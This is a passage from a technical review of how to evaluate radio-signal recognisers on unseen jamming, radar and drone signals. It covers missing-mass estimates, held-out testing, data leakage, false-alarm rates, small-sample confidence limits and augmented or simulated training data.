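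$$\hat M=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

If 12 of 1,000 intercepted signals belong to types seen once, about 1.2% of future intercepts should be of unseen types.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains the formula as a repeated experiment in which one removes each of the 1,000 intercepts in turn and checks whether its type occurs among the other 999. It doesn't for the 12 intercepts whose types were seen only once, so the proportion of removed intercepts that would have been of a new type is 12/1,000.

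The estimate is uncertain in a small sample. If the number of types seen twice, $f_2$, is six, a standard approximation gives a standard error of $\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}/n$, or about 0.5 percentage points. The estimate also cannot distinguish one unseen type that makes up 1.2% of signals from a hundred much rarer types that together make up the same share. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a small percentage of its true value for every possible distribution. An estimate of 0.01% could therefore be wrong by a large factor, which matters if the unseen type is a missile radar.

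*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to conditions with too few examples by adding up the probability of all conditions with fewer than $\tau$ examples. In data from wearable motion sensors, dividing 14 activities by sensor tilt and intensity of movement produced 78 observed conditions and a larger blind spot. When another motion-sensor dataset was divided even more finely, about 95% of the probability lay in conditions with fewer than five examples.

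That figure depends heavily on how finely the conditions are divided, since a fine enough split leaves almost every condition with fewer than five examples. A network can also do well in sparse conditions by generalising from similar ones. Pal and colleagues calculated their results from observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to anything absent from the data. Their published figures therefore cover thinly sampled conditions but not unseen ones, which the Good–Turing formula would include.

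### Repeated and withheld signals

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every observation is an independent draw from one fixed source. Radio intercepts are often not independent, because a receiver that picks up one pulse from a radar usually picks up many more. Pananjady and colleagues give an example in which observations tend to repeat the previous one, and the estimate averages at most 25% although the true missing mass averages at least 75%. Their correction compares each observation only with those outside a window of time around it, so an immediate repeat no longer makes a type look common.

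In the highway dataset, the estimate depends on what counts as an observation. Every class has at least nine snapshots, so if each snapshot counts, $f_1$ is zero and so is the estimated chance of encountering an unseen type. If each of the eight jammers counts as one observation instead, all eight types occur once and the estimate is 100%. Neither figure is meaningful for ordinary traffic, because the researchers probably chose the jammers themselves. Simulated datasets with 1,000 examples of each type also give an estimate of zero, whatever their simulators omit.

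An adversary who saves a mode for wartime breaks the second part of the assumption. Suppose that withheld modes make up a share $w$ of wartime signals and the rest follow the peacetime mix. If $M$ is the peacetime missing mass, the share of unseen types in wartime is

$$M_{\text{war}}=w+(1-w)M$$

With $M$ at 1.2% and $w$ at 30%, nearly 31% of wartime signals would be of unseen types, about 26 times the estimate. The peacetime recordings contain no information about $w$, because they would be the same if the adversary had withheld nothing. The 1.2% is still a useful forecast of how often new signals will appear in ordinary traffic, but it is not an upper limit on their share in a conflict.

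### What each measure can reveal

| Measure | Sparse known class | Missing combination | Missing condition | Type nobody listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples per class | Yes | No | No | No |
| Combinatorial coverage | With a minimum count | Yes | If somebody listed it | No |
| Set difference | With a minimum count | If it belongs to the intended use | If it belongs to the intended use | No |
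| Feature-space density | Usually | If the features reflect it | With a recording from that condition | With a recording, if the features separate it |
| Good–Turing | No, except in extended forms | Total share only, if each combination counts as a type | Total share only, if each condition counts as a type | Total share only, from a stable source |

A toll operator that sees a steady stream of jammers can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge whether its list of jammer types is nearly complete, then use combinatorial coverage to find which listed conditions lack data. The Good–Turing estimate is much less reliable for military radars, so the list for them has to include more than what has already been observed.

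Analysts can sometimes list a signal that nobody has recorded. For example, if a radar's hardware could operate at frequencies that no sensor has observed, analysts can add those frequencies to the table of conditions as an empty entry. In the five-factor example, adding one unrecorded jamming type raises the number of possible pairs from 90 to 102, so coverage falls from 100% to 88% for a training set that contains only the original 90.

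## Testing a recogniser on threats it has not seen

Coverage measures can locate a gap in a training set, but they don't show how a recogniser will respond to a signal in that gap. Developers can find out only by testing the recogniser on such a signal. They rarely have recordings of a new threat, so they remove a known type from the training data and use that type for the test. The test is meaningful only if nothing about the held-out type influences the recogniser, or the people who adjust it, before the final run.

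### The test step by step

1. Choose the held-out types before training begins, and remove every recording that contains them, including mixtures, altered copies and unlabelled recordings.
2. Divide the remaining recordings into training, validation and test sets by device, site and recording session, so that none of these appears in more than one set.
3. Choose the network, its settings and its threshold with the training and validation sets alone. For example, developers might pick the threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of the known signals in the validation set.
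4. Freeze the recogniser and test it once, on the known signals in the test set and the held-out types together.
5. Return the held-out types to the data, remove different ones, and repeat the whole procedure with an untrained network.

Mistakes are easiest to make when choosing the threshold. *Radar Active Jamming Recognition under Open World Setting* plots accuracy on known and unknown types for a range of thresholds. The plot is informative, but a developer who picked the best threshold from it would be tuning the recogniser on its test data. Zeng and colleagues avoided this by not using their six held-out mixtures to choose any settings or thresholds. Developers who need unknown signals for tuning can reserve a separate type, as Wei and colleagues did with Zigbee.

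Repeated testing on the same recordings also inflates the best score. Suppose 20 versions of a recogniser each detect 80% of unknown signals, and a developer tests them all on the same 50 recordings of such signals. If their errors are independent, the best-scoring version will score about 90%. Versions of one design tend to make the same mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the best score is still too high.

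A new type of signal often comes from a new device, so a recogniser may flag a signal as new because of its device rather than its type. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) describes a test for recognisers that identify types of epileptic seizure from electrical recordings of the brain. In each of four rounds, the researchers hold out one seizure type and train on the other three. Some patients have several seizure types, so a held-out seizure can come from a patient in the training data. The main results use only patients absent from training, for both known and held-out types. The researchers report held-out seizures from patients in the training data separately, as a check.

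A jamming test can include the same check if one device transmits several types of signal. Heublein and colleagues report that a single jammer in Area 1 of Jammertest, the Norwegian jamming trial, transmitted steady tones, sweeps and noise-like signals. If developers hold out the sweeps but train on that jammer's other signals, the recogniser can't flag a sweep just because its transmitter is unfamiliar. However, that jammer sent all the tones and sweeps in Area 1, so those recordings can't test whether the recogniser identifies a known tone or sweep from a new device. In Area 2, several jammers transmitted triangular sweeps, so developers could train on one jammer and test on another.

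### Leakage between neighbouring snapshots

Many datasets consist of a few long recordings cut into short snapshots. If a developer puts a random 20% of the snapshots in the test set, a test snapshot has at least one immediate neighbour in the training set with probability

$$1-0.2^2=0.96$$

A test sample may have a neighbour in the training set from the same recording, with the same device, receiver and background, perhaps captured a few milliseconds earlier. This data leakage lets the recogniser find the right label by recognising the recording instead of the signal.

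Overlapping snapshots make the problem worse because the same samples can appear in both the training and test data. Al-Jarrah and Alsusa cut their drone recordings into snapshots that each share half their samples with the next, and used 70% of the data for training. If they assigned the snapshots at random, about 91% of the test snapshots share half their samples with at least one training snapshot.

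Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, measured the effect with simulated data in which the correct answer is known. Each of two classes has eight recordings, and each recording has 50 segments described by 20 features. A segment $x$ from recording $r$ of class $y$ is

$$x=m_y+\nu_r+\varepsilon$$

where $m_y$ is the average of the class, $\nu_r$ is an offset that stays the same throughout the recording, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The classes differ in only one feature, which allows an accuracy of about 65% at best. The offset affects the other 19 features and has no connection with the class. It plays the part of the room, the receiver and the background signals in a real recording.

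The table shows the accuracy of a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. The strength of the offset is relative to the noise.

| Strength of the offset | Random split of segments | Whole recordings held out |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 62.8% | 61.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 49.7% |

As the offset grows, the classifier relies on it more and learns less about the real difference between the classes. Its accuracy therefore rises to 100% on the random split but falls to chance (50%) on new recordings.

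A theorem by Thomas Cover explains why a few recordings are so easy to memorise. For $N$ recordings described by $p$ features, the probability that a flat boundary can separate them by label is

$$C(N,p)=2^{1-N}\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

This equals 1 whenever $N$ is no larger than $p$. Shulman's 16 recordings have 19 irrelevant features, so even a simple classifier can learn every label from the offsets alone. If the classifier is flexible, adding recordings helps only slowly. With 64 recordings and an offset strength of 2, the random forest still scored 97.2% on the random split but 54.3% on new recordings.

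Shulman then tested the method on DroneRF, a public dataset of drone radio signals. With a random split, the classifier told two drone models apart with a macro-F1 of 0.74. When the test held out one whole recording at a time, the score fell to 0.46, about the level of guessing, so the classifier had evidently relied little on differences between the drones to reach 0.74. The dataset has only four recordings of each of these drone models, and a classifier trained on more recordings might still be able to distinguish them.

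The background class in DroneRF has a single recording, so it can't appear in both training and test without leakage. The same is true of any jamming type recorded only once. Such a type is more useful as a held-out unknown, because that role requires no training examples.

Leakage can also make a recogniser seem better at detecting unknown types than it is, even when the developer has removed all examples of those types from the training data. Test snapshots of known types that come from the same recordings as the training data lie unusually close to it, so the held-out types look distant by comparison. In use, signals of known types come from new devices and places and lie farther from the training data, so the recogniser mistakenly flags more of them as unknown.

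### The choice of stand-in

A held-out test can be easy or hard depending on which types play the unknown. In the 2021 wireless-standard experiment, for example, the two analogue signals were much easier to detect than the digital ones. A single division into known and unknown types gives one result out of many possible ones:

| Study | Types or classes | Held out together | Possible choices |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
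| *Radar Active Jamming Recognition under Open World Setting* | 9 | 2 | 36 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 12 | 3 | 220 |
| Gao and colleagues | 25 | 5 | 53,130 |

The jamming study tried three of the 36 pairs and found similar results. Zhao and colleagues divided their aircraft types in a fixed order, and Gao and colleagues also used one division. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), which holds out six of 24 drone types, calls selecting the unknown types at random an important next step. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that results from one division of their mixtures do not show how the network would perform on another.

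Developers can start by holding out one type at a time, and they don't need to try every combination. With nine types, this takes nine training runs, which is practical for small networks. This is the easiest version of the test because the network still learns from the other eight types, so developers should add some rounds that hold out several types at once.

An average over the rounds can hide a serious weakness. If a recogniser detects eight held-out types 99% of the time and the ninth 20% of the time, its average is about 90%. An adversary who can choose which signal to send can choose the ninth, so an evaluation should report the worst result alongside the average.

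The worst result is partly a matter of chance. If a recogniser detects each of nine types 90% of the time, and each type is tested on 20 independent recordings, there is a 72% chance that at least one type will score 80% or less. To check whether a type is really difficult, developers can collect more recordings of it and repeat the measurement.

Sorting the held-out types by their similarity to known ones helps analysts see which new signals the recogniser is likely to miss. Detection might, for example, fall from 99% for dissimilar types to 30% for similar ones. Developers can measure similarity from physical properties that don't depend on the network's learned features, such as bandwidth, pulse timing and the way the frequency changes. By these measures, a triangular sweep is closer to a chirp than noise is.

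Results also need to be reported separately for each signal type and noise level. *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) reports an overall accuracy of 66.24% on one public collection of radio signals, but that average combines results from very different noise levels. Below −10 decibels, noise hides most of the differences between signals, and all the methods compared perform about equally badly. Above 0 decibels, accuracy on most digital signals quickly levels off. A recogniser's detection of a held-out type at 15 decibels is therefore a poor guide to its detection of that type at −5 decibels. The study also found that difficulty depends strongly on the signal type.

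### False alarms among a million intercepts

Suppose a receiver intercepts 1,000,000 signals, of which 100 belong to unknown types. A recogniser that detects 95% of unknown signals and wrongly flags 5% of known ones produces 95 correct alerts and about 50,000 false ones. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the signals is unknown, $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

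$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)F}$$

Here only 0.19% of alerts, or one in 527, are genuine. At five minutes per alert, an analyst would need more than 4,000 hours to check the false ones. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 1,000 false alerts, which would take 83 hours to check.

A stricter threshold also misses more unknown signals. The next table assumes that novelty scores for known and unknown signals each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average score is 3.29 points higher for unknown signals. These values reproduce the 95% and 5% in the example.

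| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 95% | 95 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 83% | 83 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 58 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 33% | 33 | 100 | 25% |

The AUROC is 0.99 in every row because it summarises performance across all thresholds. Despite this excellent score, no row combines a high detection rate with a manageable number of false alerts. To make half the alerts correct, the operator would have to raise the threshold until the recogniser found only about 21 of the 100 unknown signals.

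The AUROC is insensitive here because it gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%. Rates below 0.1% make up a thousandth of that range, so a recogniser that detected nothing at those rates would lose at most 0.001 in AUROC, even if an operator could accept only those rates.

In Shulman's published drone-detection test, the AUROC was 0.978, but the classifier detected only 72% of drone signals at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detection rate had a standard deviation of 27.5 percentage points across test rounds. Both the AUROC and the detection rate may be too high, because the only background recording appeared in both the training and test data.

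*IriSig-Spoof* (2026) tests whether a recogniser can identify individual satellites and reject transmitters that imitate them. The known test signals come from a later day than the training signals, and the unknown ones are real spoofing signals recorded outdoors. The scoring method with the highest AUROC, 0.9715, rejected 85.8% of the spoofing signals. *IriSig-Spoof* recommends a different scoring method when matching accepted signals to the right satellite matters more.

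The AUROC does not depend on those names. A recogniser that separated known from unknown signals perfectly but called every chirp a single tone would have an AUROC of 1. For this reason, *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) strongly discourages using it for open-set tests. The alternative is to report the share of known signals that a recogniser accepts and names correctly, and the share of unknown signals it wrongly accepts.

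Combining several snapshots can reduce false alerts. If each intercept consisted of three snapshots with independent errors, and the system raised an alert only when the recogniser flagged all three, false alerts would fall from 50,000 to 125 and correct alerts from 95 to 86. But errors are seldom that independent. A known radar with a slightly unusual pulse may look unfamiliar every time it transmits, and three snapshots of it would then trigger an alert almost as often as one.

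### What a small test can establish

A 20% test share of the nine noise-jamming snapshots in the first German highway dataset is about two recordings, and even a perfect score on those two is weak evidence. When a recogniser makes no errors in $n$ independent trials, the highest error rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a recogniser makes no errors in two trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 78%. After 30 trials without an error, the limit is 9.5%, so the recogniser may still fail almost one time in ten. It takes 59 trials without an error to support a claim that the error rate is below 5%, and 299 to support a claim that it is below 1%. A single error in 30 trials raises the limit to about 15%.

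Measuring false-alarm rates takes even larger tests because the acceptable rates are so low. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a recogniser must process about 3,000 known signals without a false alarm. A laboratory with a few hundred independent recordings can't support that claim, however well its recogniser performs.

The formula counts independent trials, and snapshots from the same recording are not independent. If each recording supplies $m$ snapshots whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ snapshots contain about as much information as

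$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Thirty snapshots from three recordings, with a correlation of 0.5, count as between five and six. If the recogniser identifies all 30, its true error rate could still be around 42%.

Shulman argues that the number of recordings determines the uncertainty, but his own margin of error for the two drone models seems too narrow. He resampled the individual predictions to get a 95% range of 0.44 to 0.47. Those predictions come from only eight recordings, so another eight could give a result well outside that range.

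The held-out types are also a small sample. If a recogniser passes the test with each of nine types held out in turn, the same formula shows that up to 28% of new types could still defeat it, assuming new threats are drawn at random from the same population as the nine. Only testing with more types would reduce that figure, however many recordings of the nine are added. A real adversary also does not choose threats at random.

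### When the stand-ins are too familiar

The network has not seen the held-out types in training, but its designers know what they are. In *Radar Active Jamming Recognition under Open World Setting*, the researchers simulated all nine jamming types themselves in MATLAB, and all are forms of suppression jamming. They already knew the problem when they chose the length of the recordings, the structure of the network and the way it measures distance. They could make these choices without looking at the test data, but each choice may suit the nine types better than a signal the team had never imagined.

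A shared simulator also gives known and unknown signals the same idealised transmitter, noise and sampling. This has the advantage of removing irrelevant differences that could reveal the unknown types. But it also means the test doesn't measure how well the recogniser would handle a new waveform that came with new hardware and a new background.

Using familiar signals as stand-ins for new threats could make a test too easy or too hard, and it isn't clear in advance which. Nine kinds of suppression jamming resemble one another more than they resemble many other signals. A new threat with a very different structure might be easier to detect than any of them, while a new radar mode whose pulses nearly match a known mode could be harder. The test result applies to types like the stand-ins and gives no upper bound on the error rate for other types.

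A simple calculation shows how much this uncertainty can matter. Suppose that a recogniser detects 95% of signals like the stand-ins, and that 60% of future unknown signals will be like them. If nobody knows how well it detects the remaining 40%, its overall detection rate could be anywhere from

$$0.6\times0.95=57\%\qquad\text{to}\qquad 0.6\times0.95+0.4=97\%$$

A larger test with the same stand-ins would estimate the 95% more precisely but barely narrow the range. Developers also have no good way to estimate the 60%, because it depends on signals nobody has seen.

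Held-out tests are still useful despite this objection. If a recogniser can't detect a signal type that was left out of its training data but generated by the same simulator, it is unlikely to be reliable with a foreign radar. The tests are therefore more useful for identifying weak recognisers than for confirming that a recogniser is good.

### Independent teams and live trials

A test is more convincing when the developers do not choose the unknown signals. They hand over a frozen recogniser, and a separate team tests it on signals chosen or built in secret. In a blind contest, several developers submit answers for the same unlabelled recordings, and the organisers release the labels only afterwards. This prevents developers from adjusting their systems to the unknown types, but the organisers, like the developers, can only include threats they think of.

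Developers can also split an archive by date, training on everything recorded before a certain day and testing on signal types first observed later. Those types come from real changes in what people transmit, and they appear after the training data was collected, as new threats would in use. The developers must not have seen the later recordings while designing the system. Even then, the test covers only signals that some sensor has managed to record.

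Live trials add real transmitters and surroundings. At Jammertest, the published schedule gives researchers reliable labels, and some sessions vary the transmitted power. In one series, the organisers raised a noise-like signal from −21 to 47 dBm in 2 dB steps, so a team could measure the weakest level at which its recogniser still works.

The recordings have already exposed weaknesses that tests within one area missed. However, Jammertest is not blind, because its transmission plan is public and developers can prepare for the listed signal types. The organisers could make part of it blind by adding a few unlisted signals and publishing their details only after the teams submit their answers.

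Even then, a trial can include only the devices and waveforms available to its organisers. Many of those devices resemble the jammers that a toll operator or airport might encounter, so the results are directly useful to such organisations. The results are weaker evidence of how a recogniser would handle a military radar's reserve mode, because the radar's owner is unlikely to reveal that mode in a public trial.

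### Official test guidance

The US military has issued separate test guidance for machine learning. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing examines whether a system works for its users under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier testing, while engineers are still developing a system. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals state what testers must do and guidebooks explain how to do it.

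Officials acknowledge that unfamiliar conditions are a problem. A keynote on the work of the Pentagon's operational test office, published by the systems-engineering research centre SERC (2024), lists adaptation to new scenarios and threats among the main challenges, along with adequate testing in environments that are hard to reproduce physically. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Department of Defense's developmental test office, adds that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the necessary methods and tools are still emerging. Neither statement sets a minimum detection rate for unknown signals or specifies how many signal types to hold out.

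The choice of measure is also unsettled. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends revising test measures repeatedly, because technical scores for a component or system may not directly reflect how it performs in operations. The AUROC is one such score. For a warning receiver, testers could instead count missed threats and false alerts per flight, then check whether crews still respond to the alerts.

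Armed forces already have organisations that could run independent tests. The US Air Force, for example, created its test centre in 1951 to centralise and standardise the testing of aircraft, missiles and other systems, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Such a centre could keep a collection of signals hidden from developers and test each new recogniser on it. It would have to add new signals regularly, because developers learn something about the collection from every result they receive.

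## Filling the gaps with augmented, simulated and newly captured signals

Developers can fill a gap in a training set by recording more signals, making altered copies of existing recordings (augmentation), or simulating new signals. Recording costs the most and produces the most realistic examples. Simulation is cheap and can produce waveforms that nobody has recorded, but networks trained only on simulated signals have usually done badly on real ones. Augmentation falls between the two in cost and realism.

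| Source | Main cost | Realism | Gaps it can fill | Gaps it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured | Equipment, staff, permits and months of recording | Includes the real transmitter, path and receiver | Any signal that somebody transmits within range | Withheld and future signals |
| Augmented | Original recordings and a few days of computing | Keeps the original transmitter, path and receiver | Other noise levels, frequency offsets and sampling rates | New types, devices and sites |
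| Simulated | Knowledge of the signal and a few days of computing | Includes only the effects that developers model | Any waveform that developers can describe | Waveforms nobody thought of and hardware effects nobody modelled |

### How augmentation alters a recording

Three simple changes cover many of the conditions a receiver meets. Software can add noise, shift the frequency and change the sampling rate:

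$$x'[n]=x(rn)\,e^{j2\pi\delta n}+w[n]$$

Here $x(rn)$ is the original recording read in steps of $r$ samples instead of one, $\delta$ is the frequency shift as a fraction of the sampling rate, and $w$ is the added noise.

Adding noise to a strong recording turns it into a weak example. In a recording with an SNR of 20 decibels, the noise has 0.01 times the power of the signal. To lower the SNR to 5 decibels, where the noise has 0.316 times the signal's power, software has to add noise with 0.306 times the signal's power. Software cannot turn a weak recording into a strong one by simply subtracting the random noise.

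The frequency shift imitates a receiver tuned slightly off the signal's centre frequency. Multiplying each IQ sample by a steadily rotating phase moves the whole spectrum up or down in frequency without changing its shape.

Changing the sampling rate makes a signal look wider or narrower relative to the recorded band. Reading a chirp at twice the original speed doubles its frequency range and halves its duration, so its slope becomes four times as steep. Resampling could therefore partly repair a dataset such as *SKANet*'s, in which every chirp has the same slope. It can also make very specific labels wrong. Wielenberg and colleagues, for example, label fast, medium and slow chirps separately, so a resampled slow chirp might need a different label.

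None of these changes turns a chirp into a pulsed signal or a known radar mode into a new one. Because the label normally stays the same, augmentation requires no extra labelling but cannot add a signal type. The copies also share the original's transmitter and reflections. Making ten altered copies of each of the nine noise-jamming snapshots from the first German highway would give 99 examples, including the originals, but they would all come from the same nine moments.

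### The Virginia Tech comparison

*Training Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Radio Frequency Systems* is an early attempt to measure how useful each source of training data is. A team led from Virginia Tech used recordings made with two software-defined radios at the university's Kentland Farms over four months in 2018. The researchers kept about 2.4 million examples of each waveform and set aside a tenth for testing.

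The experiments used communication signals, not jammers, in three tasks of increasing difficulty. The first task had two kinds of phase modulation and plain noise. The second added two denser digital modulations, making five classes, and the third added AM, FM and three kinds of frequency-shift modulation, making ten.

For each task, they trained the same network design on different amounts of data from five sources:

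- captured signals alone;
- simulated signals with assumed noise levels, frequency offsets and sampling rates;
- simulated signals with the distribution of those conditions measured in the captured data;
- captured signals plus altered copies in the assumed conditions;
- captured signals plus altered copies in the measured conditions.

The assumed conditions included SNRs from 0 to 20 decibels and frequency offsets of up to 10% of the sampling rate. Each recording could have up to ten altered copies. The team tested every network on both captured and simulated signals.

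The networks trained on simulated signals did well on simulated test signals, but their accuracy on captured signals was generally no better than twice chance, or about 20% with ten waveforms. Using measured conditions made little difference. It raised average accuracy on captured signals by a relative 5% with three waveforms and 8% with five, and lowered it by about 5% with ten.

The researchers attribute this failure to effects their simulator left out, including imperfections in the radios and everything that happens to a signal between them. The result is strong evidence against simulating only noise and tuning errors, but weaker evidence against simulation in general. Networks trained on captured data also had an advantage because their test signals came from the same site and pair of radios as their training signals.

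### How many examples would be enough?

To estimate how much data a network would need, the team fitted curves to its results. If $a$ is the accuracy on captured signals and $n$ is the number of training examples per class, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}=p_1\left(\log_{10}n-p_2\right)$$

For captured data and ten waveforms, $p_1$ is 0.627 and $p_2$ is 3.573. With these values, each tenfold increase in data multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by about 1.9. With all 2.15 million training examples per class, the curve gives an accuracy of about 85%, or 5.6 correct answers for each wrong one. Reaching 95%, or 19 correct answers for each wrong one, would take 86 times as much data.

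The table shows the estimated number of examples per class for 95% accuracy.

| Training data | Three waveforms | Five waveforms | Ten waveforms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Captured | 6.7 million | 560 million | 185 million |
| Augmented, measured conditions | 3.9 million | 432 million | 332 million |
| Augmented, assumed conditions | 11.2 million | 3,170 million | 609 million |

Most of these figures are extrapolations far beyond the available data, and they depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight-line fit to the same results implies that 100% accuracy on ten waveforms would take 9.5 million captured examples per class, about a twentieth of what the curve requires for 95%. Clark and Michaels later explained that a straight line underestimates the need for data because it errs in the same direction at both ends of the measured range. The curve is also optimistic in assuming that enough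 data would bring accuracy to 100%.

Another reason for caution is that recognising five waveforms appears to take more data than recognising ten. This may be because the two dense modulations are the hardest to tell apart, and they make up two-fifths of the classes in the smaller task but only a fifth in the larger one. The number of classes is therefore a poor guide to how much data a jamming recogniser would need.

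The augmented totals include both the recordings and their copies. If every recording had ten copies, 332 million examples would require only about 30 million recordings. Augmentation can be worthwhile even when an altered copy is less useful than a new recording, because it saves time. The team estimated that capturing 185 million examples of each of the ten waveforms would take 1,093 days of continuous transmission, whereas it generated each augmented dataset in two to four days.

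With a fixed number of recordings, adding copies altered to match the measured conditions improved accuracy, but copies altered to match assumed conditions often reduced it. With ten waveforms, copies based on assumed conditions helped only above about 72,000 recordings per class, by roughly 1.5 percentage points. Both kinds helped when there were too few recordings for the network to learn anything from them alone. Developers with a small collection should therefore measure its noise and tuning errors before altering it, although a very small collection may not show their full range.

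### More realistic simulation

Clark and Michaels also compared the sources at a fixed size of a million examples per class, with ten waveforms. Fitted accuracy on captured signals was 81% for captured training data, 76% for augmented data and 20% for simulated data. They found that adding more simulated data brought almost no improvement.

More recently, *CorteXforge* reports a similar result for a network trained on RadioML2018, a widely used simulated collection of 24 communication waveforms. The network identified 61.4% of the simulated test signals but only 23.2% of signals transmitted over the air in a shielded room. Chance is about 4%, so the network had learned something useful. Its accuracy on the real signals did not clearly improve as they grew stronger, which suggests that noise was not the main problem.

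RadioML2018 doesn't include the imperfections of real radios, so a more realistic simulator might give better results. Wielenberg and colleagues simulated 102 variants of interference using ray tracing, which calculates how signals travel and reflect in a three-dimensional model of a building. Within the simulation, their network identified nearly all the main types and 71.99% of the exact variants. But training on these signals gave only 37.8% accuracy on the Jammertest recordings. The signals and surroundings both differed, so it is unclear how much of the error came from the simulator, but realistic reflections alone were not enough to make simulated training data work in every setting.

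Simulation has been more useful as a first stage of training. *CorteXforge* continued training the network trained on RadioML2018, using between 0.1% and 100% of the over-the-air training set. At every size, this network matched or outperformed one trained only on the over-the-air signals, and the benefit was greatest when those signals were scarce. The smallest share contains roughly 80 recordings per waveform, about as many as the largest interference class recorded on the first German highway. The test used a receiver absent from training, but all the receivers were in the same room, so the benefit might be smaller at a new site.

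Some kinds of knowledge may transfer from simulated to real signals better than others. *RF-Analyzer* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about spectrograms in words. After training only on simulated spectrograms, the model could reliably describe the physical structure of real signals. Such a description could help an analyst even when the model cannot name the signal, because bandwidth and timing are meaningful for a type that has no label yet.

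### Random waveforms as "something else"

Developers can also simulate signals without trying to imitate real threats. They generate waveforms at random and put them all in an extra class called "something else", so that the recogniser learns narrower limits for each known type. In the earlier example of a recogniser that calls everything above a certain feature value a chirp, random signals with a value of 90 would teach it that some signals above that value are not chirps.

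The method works only if new threats resemble the random signals more than they resemble the known ones. If all the random waveforms look like noise, the recogniser may learn to label only noise-like signals as unknown, and still classify a new, orderly waveform as a chirp. The random waveforms therefore need to vary in structure, and some need to resemble the known types.

*Approaching Domain Generalization with Embeddings for Robust Discrimination and Recognition* (Henneke and Kurth, 2025) provides the best evidence that training on random waveforms can help with real signals. Henneke and Kurth invented 1,000 communication protocols and trained a network to tell them apart, without using an extra class. They hoped the network would learn features useful for any protocol.

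Their software invents a protocol by picking a type of modulation and its settings. It then sets whether the transmitter sends continuously or in bursts, and builds a frame with a synchronisation pattern, a header and random data. It also gives each training signal a random phase, a frequency offset, simulated reflections and noise.

The researchers tested the network on 880 recordings of 18 real signal types, including Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and the control links of several drones. None of these recordings had influenced its training. The network judged whether two recordings were of the same type by the distance between their features. With a threshold that wrongly matched one in 1,000 pairs of different types, it matched about 70% of pairs of the same type. Two sets of features designed by experts matched 17% and 26%.

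The network would correctly match about 14,800 pairs and wrongly match about 370. That is accurate enough to group many unfamiliar recordings before anyone has identified them, so an analyst could label a whole group at once.

However, ten of the 18 types came from a single transmitter each, so the network may have matched some recordings by their device instead of their protocol. The test signals were also strong, with SNRs above 23 decibels, and performance fell as the researchers added noise. Digital communication protocols have a lot in common, so 1,000 random ones may cover the real ones fairly well. It is less clear what a random jammer or radar mode should look like. Henneke and Kurth leave recognising unknown signals for later work, so they report no detection rate for new threats.

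Neural networks can also generate training signals by imitating recordings. *A Deep Generative Model for Synthesizing Labeled Wireless Signals* (2026) reports that the generated signals have physical features much like those of real ones, both with and without a clear path between transmitter and receiver. Such a generator can add examples of known conditions, but if it imitates its training data well, it will also reproduce any gaps in that data.

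In the drone study by Gao and colleagues, generated signals helped only when the earlier layers of the network stayed frozen; otherwise, the network learned to recognise them as artificial. Random waveforms carry the same risk if they are simulated and all the known signals come from real receivers. Developers can reduce this risk by simulating known types as well, so that a signal's origin does not reveal whether it is known.

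### Adding a type from a few recordings

A prototypical network, such as the one Ott and colleagues used on the first German highway dataset, can add a new signal type without full retraining once an analyst has labelled a few recordings of it. The network assigns each signal to the class with the nearest average features, so it only has to average the features of the new examples. A single recording is enough in principle, but its peculiarities then define the whole class. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 within the class, the average of nine independent recordings has a typical error of about 0.33, compared with 1 for a single recording.

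The method fails if the network gives the new type almost the same features as an old one, so Ott and colleagues used a quadruplet loss to prepare the features. Each training step compares an example $a$ with one of the same class, $p$, one of an easily confused class, $s$, and one of another class, $q$:

$$L=\max\left(d_{ap}-d_{as}+\alpha_1,\,0\right)+\max\left(d_{as}-d_{aq}+\alpha_2,\,0\right)$$

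Here $d$ is the distance between the features of two examples, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the required margins. Suppose the distances to $p$, $s$ and $q$ are 2, 3 and 10, with $\alpha_1 = 2$ and $\alpha_2 = 5$. The second term is zero because $q$ is already far enough away. The first term is 1 because the confusing example should be at least 2 units farther away than the matching one but is only 1 unit farther. Training then moves the matching example closer and the confusing one away.

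The quadruplet loss raised the F2 score from 0.363 to 0.431. A triplet loss, which leaves out the fourth example, from the easily confused class, scored 0.424, so most of the improvement came from comparing examples during training, and the fourth example added little.

### Adding types without forgetting old ones

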